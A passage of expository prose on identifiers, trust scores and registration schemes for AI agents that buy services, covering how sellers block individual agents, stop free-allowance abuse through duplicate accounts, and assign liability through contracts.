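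*KYA* (2026), short for "Know Your Agents", is a more ambitious design. It puts human users, agents and automated service accounts into a single system of trust scores and records who delegated what to whom. Its rules come from the platform, the customer and signed outside recommendations, and a new rule can only tighten the existing limits. This is a good way to limit helper agents, but a trust score is less useful after a loss, when the seller needs someone who can pay.

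The main advantage of an agent identifier over an ordinary account is that the seller can act on one agent at a time. If one of an operator's ten agents starts sending a thousand requests a second, the seller can block it and leave the other nine working. An operator can get much of this today by giving each agent its own key, but each key works with only one seller. With an identifier, the registering company can cancel the agent's registration once, and every seller that checks the registration will refuse the agent.

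Identifiers could also stop an operator from collecting extra free allowances by opening many accounts. If the registering company gives each seller one unchanging code for each operator, the data company can see that 60 new accounts belong to the research agent's operator and give them a single free allowance. The code can differ from seller to seller, so that sellers can't combine their records to track the operator. Only the registering company could connect the codes, so it matters who that company is and who can demand its records.

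None of this works if anyone can register an agent without being identified. An identifier from a public register full of placeholders, like the one Xiong and colleagues examined, gives a seller nobody to contact. An identifier also doesn't establish what the agent was allowed to buy. *Law at the Speed of AI* says that the new products give a seller evidence of who an agent is and what it can technically do, but that contracts still determine its authority and who is responsible for losses. A compute seller that wants the operator to pay for whatever a registered agent rents should say so in its terms before it provides the first machine.
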